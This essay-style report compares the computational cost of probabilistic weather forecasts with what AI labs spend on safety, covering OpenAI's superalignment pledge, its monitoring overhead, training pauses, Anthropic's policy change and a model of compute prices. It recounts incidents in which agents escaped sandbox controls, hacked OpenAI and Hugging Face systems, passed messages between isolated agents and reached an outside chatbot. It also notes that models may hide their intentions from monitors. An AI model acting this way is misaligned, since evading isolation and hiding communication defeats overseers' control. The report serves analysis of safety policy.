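If moving relief supplies before a disaster costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of losses, an aid agency should move them whenever the probability of the disaster is above 10%. The agency could learn from a single forecast only whether the model predicts the disaster, not how likely the disaster is.

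According to *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Buizza and colleagues, 2013), Dutch Rail received a warning when the chance of significant snow reached 10% and then considered running fewer trains. It knew some warnings would be false alarms and was prepared to explain to passengers that the alternative was being stuck at a station for much of the day. Energy traders also bought forecasts of the probability that wind or solar power would cross certain levels. Palmer cites a study in which farmers in rural Bangladesh readily used flood probabilities to decide whether to move their livestock to higher ground.

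These examples show that the forecasts can be valuable, but many users did not want them. Robert Mureau, who helped develop the ensemble and later sold forecasts commercially, wrote in the same 2013 article that people should want probabilities but don't. Customers who could choose the probability at which they received a warning almost always asked for about 66%, even when a lower threshold would have suited them better. Mureau found that it took many discussions of costs and losses to change their minds.

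### What machine learning has changed

Neural networks can now produce ensembles with far less computation. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Alet and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of past weather. The model starts with random noise and refines it into a prediction for 12 hours ahead, based on the two previous states of the atmosphere. It then uses that prediction to make the next one. Starting from different noise gives a different forecast. A 15-day forecast takes eight minutes.

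GenCast outperformed ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variables and lead times, and also predicted extreme weather and tropical cyclones better. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on a successor to GenCast, points out that this comparison scored the two systems against different estimates of the true weather. That paper tested GenCast under operational conditions and still treated it as the best existing system.

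*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes ECMWF's own AI ensemble. ECMWF trained the network to minimise a version of the CRPS adjusted for the small number of runs, so it learns to produce a suitable spread without anyone designing the disturbances. The AI ensemble beat the physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times.

This system became operational on July 1, 2025, with 51 runs. ECMWF (2025) reported improvements of up to 20%, forecasts more than ten times faster and energy use about 1,000 times lower. If that energy reduction applies to the whole ensemble, all 51 AI runs together use about 5% of the energy of one physics-based run. Part of the reduction comes from a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km. By the earlier rule, that alone would cut the physics model's compute by a factor of about 40.

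ECMWF still needs the physics-based system, which supplies the AI system's starting conditions and produces more detailed forecasts. It also predicted surface wind speeds better than the AI system when ECMWF checked both against weather station measurements. Sample runs from both ensembles underestimated the heaviest rain from Storm Hans, which brought up to 446 mm in a day to the southern Alps in April 2025. ECMWF has since introduced a second version of its AI system and stopped publishing charts from four outside AI models.

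Running 51 AI forecasts instead of one still takes about 5,000% more computation, but each run uses so little energy that the increase hardly matters. As in amortised inference, most of the computation has moved into training. Forecasters can check the fast approximation against decades of records and then against the next day's weather.

### Who pays, and why AI is different

Public agencies pay for most of this work. Their job is to provide good forecasts, and better probabilities make those forecasts better. The countries that fund ECMWF also bear the losses from storms and floods, and businesses that lose money on wrong forecasts have reason to pay for better ones. An AI company, by contrast, would pay for a guardrail itself, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who are not its customers.

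Forecasters can also show quickly that the money was well spent. If they give 1,000 independent events a 10% probability, about 100 should happen. If 200 do, the forecasts are clearly wrong. A global weather service can collect that many results within weeks. But if an AI company says its guardrail keeps the chance of a catastrophe below 1% a year, it would take about 300 years without one to support that claim with 95% confidence, and the AI system would have changed long before then.

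AI companies could sensibly start by checking a guardrail's predictions of common, minor failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong file, but good calibration on those failures would not establish good calibration on catastrophes. Weather forecasters face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Stefano Tibaldi, who helped start ECMWF's work on ensembles, wrote in 2013 that the statistics for checking forecasts of rare events were very poor, although those events are often the main reason for running an ensemble.

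## OpenAI's 20% pledge and what labs spend on safety

ECMWF publishes the number and resolution of its runs, so outsiders can estimate how much computing its ensemble adds. AI companies disclose much less about their safety spending, and the best-known figure comes from a pledge. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which OpenAI disbanded ten months after the announcement.

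### What the 20% meant

The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Many readers missed this limit. A South China Morning Post headline, for example, said the work would use a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

The announcement also didn't specify how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever told its members. The pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

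The difference is large. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, and the number it used doubled every year, from 100,000 in the first year to 800,000 in the fourth:

| Reading of the promise | Chips for alignment in the first year | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips every year | 20,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 chips every year | 5,000 | 1.3% |
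| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous reading, the pledge could have amounted to about 5% of OpenAI's compute. Taken literally, the pledge gives OpenAI until July 2027 to fulfill it.

### Refused requests

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, and all said that it never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but senior staff routinely turned down the team's requests. Five of the people said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

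A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. That share fits the third reading in the table, so it doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its word. But if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have had little reason to disband the team in the first year.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and promised to keep improving safety work. They emphasised rigorous testing of models under development, which this report calls a heuristic approach, over theoretical work on making future models safe.

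OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. In a letter to US senators later in 2024, it said that it was upholding the commitment and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI promised the compute for "superintelligence alignment" and described work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as additional. Counting that work towards the 20% would change the pledge.

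A promise like this is hard to enforce even inside a company. Google's rule that every new Gboard language model must have a privacy guarantee gave engineers a clear test to apply before each launch. OpenAI's promise had no such test, and the team had to compete for chips with products that earned money. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to get the chips, and he stopped working at OpenAI after the vote.

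### What OpenAI's monitoring costs

OpenAI gave a more precise figure in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the share varies substantially between workloads.

The monitoring is a cascade, like Anthropic's safety classifiers, but its later stages are automated investigators. They check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get around safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

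This 20% is an overhead on particular workloads, unrelated to the 20% in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, and its share of a whole training run may be small. By the earlier estimate for reinforcement learning with one full-size reward model, generating answers takes about a sixth of the arithmetic. Monitoring that part at a 20% overhead would add about 3% to the run's arithmetic, and somewhat more to its chip time because generation is slow. For evaluations and everyday use, which are almost entirely inference, the overhead would be close to the full 20%.

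That is twice the level Leike thought might be prohibitive for a product, and far above the figure for Anthropic's classifiers. But much of OpenAI's monitoring covers internal work that customers never see, where Leike expected labs to tolerate a higher tax. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a spokesperson also said the company would not pass the expense on directly to customers.

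The monitoring is a heuristic, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have shown (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew this and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

Neither OpenAI's figure nor Anthropic's shows a lab's total spending on safety research. Staff numbers could help, but they are also scarce. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after its own models got out of test environments.

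### Pauses as payment in time

Labs can also delay their models for safety, which Leike called a time-to-deployment tax. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, both times after a model had escaped its restrictions.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a research model it did not plan to release. The model got around controls meant to keep it off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents meant to be isolated from one another left messages in an internal service for storing software packages. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

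OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold. The company also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

On September 20, another agent working on a search task in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. 北京商报 adds that OpenAI would not restart the agent's training run, although the run's rewards already penalised such escapes. OpenAI therefore lost the compute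 it had used for that run, as well as the time.

Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days. If OpenAI lost that much time every year, its work would take about 7% longer. This figure is rough because each pause covered only some kinds of work, and it excludes the delay to the largest run. Still, 25 days is much less than the nine months Leike's team needed to align GPT-3. Pausing may also waste less computing capacity than it appears to, since a company can use the idle chips for something else. OpenAI was short of chips at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity.

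OpenAI expects to pause training again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

### New rules for training

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out what the company now does at each stage of a model's development. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the rules in detail. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

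During research, OpenAI uses other safeguards as well as alignment to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, behind several layers of isolation, and continually has its strongest models try to break out. It monitors everything these models produce. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

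OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. For now, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. OpenAI has also begun letting outside groups examine its work from within the company, starting with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

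As with Spectre and Meltdown, a public emergency persuaded OpenAI to accept overheads it had previously avoided. Before July, it had monitored only the uses it considered most dangerous. None of the new measures requires computing a Bayesian posterior or comes with a mathematical guarantee. A lab could include a proved bound on harm in a safety case, but OpenAI wrote its guidelines in response to incidents in which agents found gaps in networks, and better isolation addresses those more directly.

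Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not follow it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report as evidence. Siddiqui reports that Altman later discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with rival labs, which would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone.

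### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. This commitment applied even if no other lab stopped. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. By its reasoning, if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

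Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act, and governments had moved slowly. Anthropic said it had added its existing protections, including the classifiers, "at reasonable costs", but that some of the stronger ones it had planned, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

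The new policy keeps the existing protections, and Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports on risk. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It would also delay them if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show its own risks are contained, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same.

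Under a third clause, which matters more for Bayesian methods, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match any significantly better protection that a competitor introduces, if it can do so at comparable or lower cost. A method that needs little compute could therefore spread through the industry. The clause might also apply if a rival accepted a 100% overhead for a Bayesian guardrail, but Anthropic would not have to delay any model while it caught up.

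Critics saw the change as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider labs' safety commitments worthless. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will weaken their own policies. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for those goals, but did not.

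Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors lacked similar ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because that could force it to pause. Williams and Freund would rather have an honest account of what Anthropic will do than a promise it would not keep. This defence is reasonable, but it also confirms that voluntary promises weaken when keeping them becomes expensive.

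### When cheaper compute does not buy safety

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* explains why falling compute prices might not help safety, even if labs neglect it because compute is expensive. Its author, writing as quevivasbien, co-wrote a formal model of this question with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu.

In the model, several developers compete to build a dangerous technology. Each divides its spending between performance, which helps it beat its rivals, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. Safety may also become more expensive as performance rises, and a parameter, θ (theta), sets how quickly.

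A simplified version with two identical labs shows the mechanism. Each lab has a fixed budget that buys 100 units of compute. It spends x units on safety and y on performance. Its chance of winning is its share of the two labs' combined performance compute, and

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × x / y^θ

Each lab chooses the split that gives it the best chance of winning without causing a disaster. The constant A is set so that both labs start with 20 units of compute on safety and 80 on performance. Then the price of compute halves, so each budget buys 200 units instead of 100.

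| θ | Safety compute before | Safety compute after | Disaster risk per lab before | Disaster risk per lab after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 100 | 30 of 200 | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| 1 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 200 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20 of 100 | 53 of 200 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

When θ is 0, the cost of safety doesn't depend on how capable the system is, and cheaper compute makes both labs safer. They use part of the saving to compete harder, so safety's share of the budget falls from 20% to 15%. When θ is 2, cheaper compute leads the labs to more than double their spending on safety, but their risk still rises because the extra safety compute doesn't make up for how much more dangerous their systems become.

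In the published model, too, cheaper compute raises safety among identical competitors only if a uniform increase in spending on safety and performance improves safety faster than performance. Otherwise, higher compute prices would make everyone safer, which is a version of the argument for slowing AI development.

The value of θ probably differs between safety methods. It appears to be low for probes, which work better on larger models, and much higher for exact Bayesian inference, judging by the exploding bandit results. If more capable agents need guardrails that consider many more hypotheses, labs would need better algorithms, because cheaper chips will not make exact inference affordable.

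According to quevivasbien, safety tends to be highest when one developer is far ahead, and it can be especially low when the leader has only a small advantage, because developers who are behind may give up safety to catch up. This supports Anthropic's claim that it can pause only with a clear lead, and it fits Bengio's account of labs too absorbed in competition to try a new method.

A modest subsidy for a careful developer can backfire if its rivals respond by taking more risks. The paper that presents the model describes discounts tied to behaviour as more promising, such as lower compute prices for developers that pass a safety audit. Such an audit could reward a lab for using a method with a proved bound if the auditors gave proofs more credit than test results.

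### What the law asks for

Governments could also require a bound directly, for example by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe for each model. Current laws for leading labs seem to require documents instead. Anthropic describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund add that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the European code calls for safety and security reports.

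Neither account mentions a limit on the probability of harm, although the detailed rules may contain other numerical criteria. Anthropic notes that laws such as SB 53 may define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds. Such a definition determines which harms count but doesn't limit how probable a developer may let them become.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. The framework applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI's voluntary rules go further because they apply from training onward.

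The companies' own standards are qualitative as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of its most capable models. OpenAI's leadership decides whether safeguards meet this standard, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained catastrophic risk, and says outside bodies would ideally decide which arguments are good enough.

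A lab can therefore meet these standards with the tests, monitoring and written reasoning it already has. A regulator that demanded a numerical bound would give labs a reason to pay for methods like Bengio's. But the regulator would first need a way to check the number, since a lab could reach almost any figure by assuming a convenient prior.
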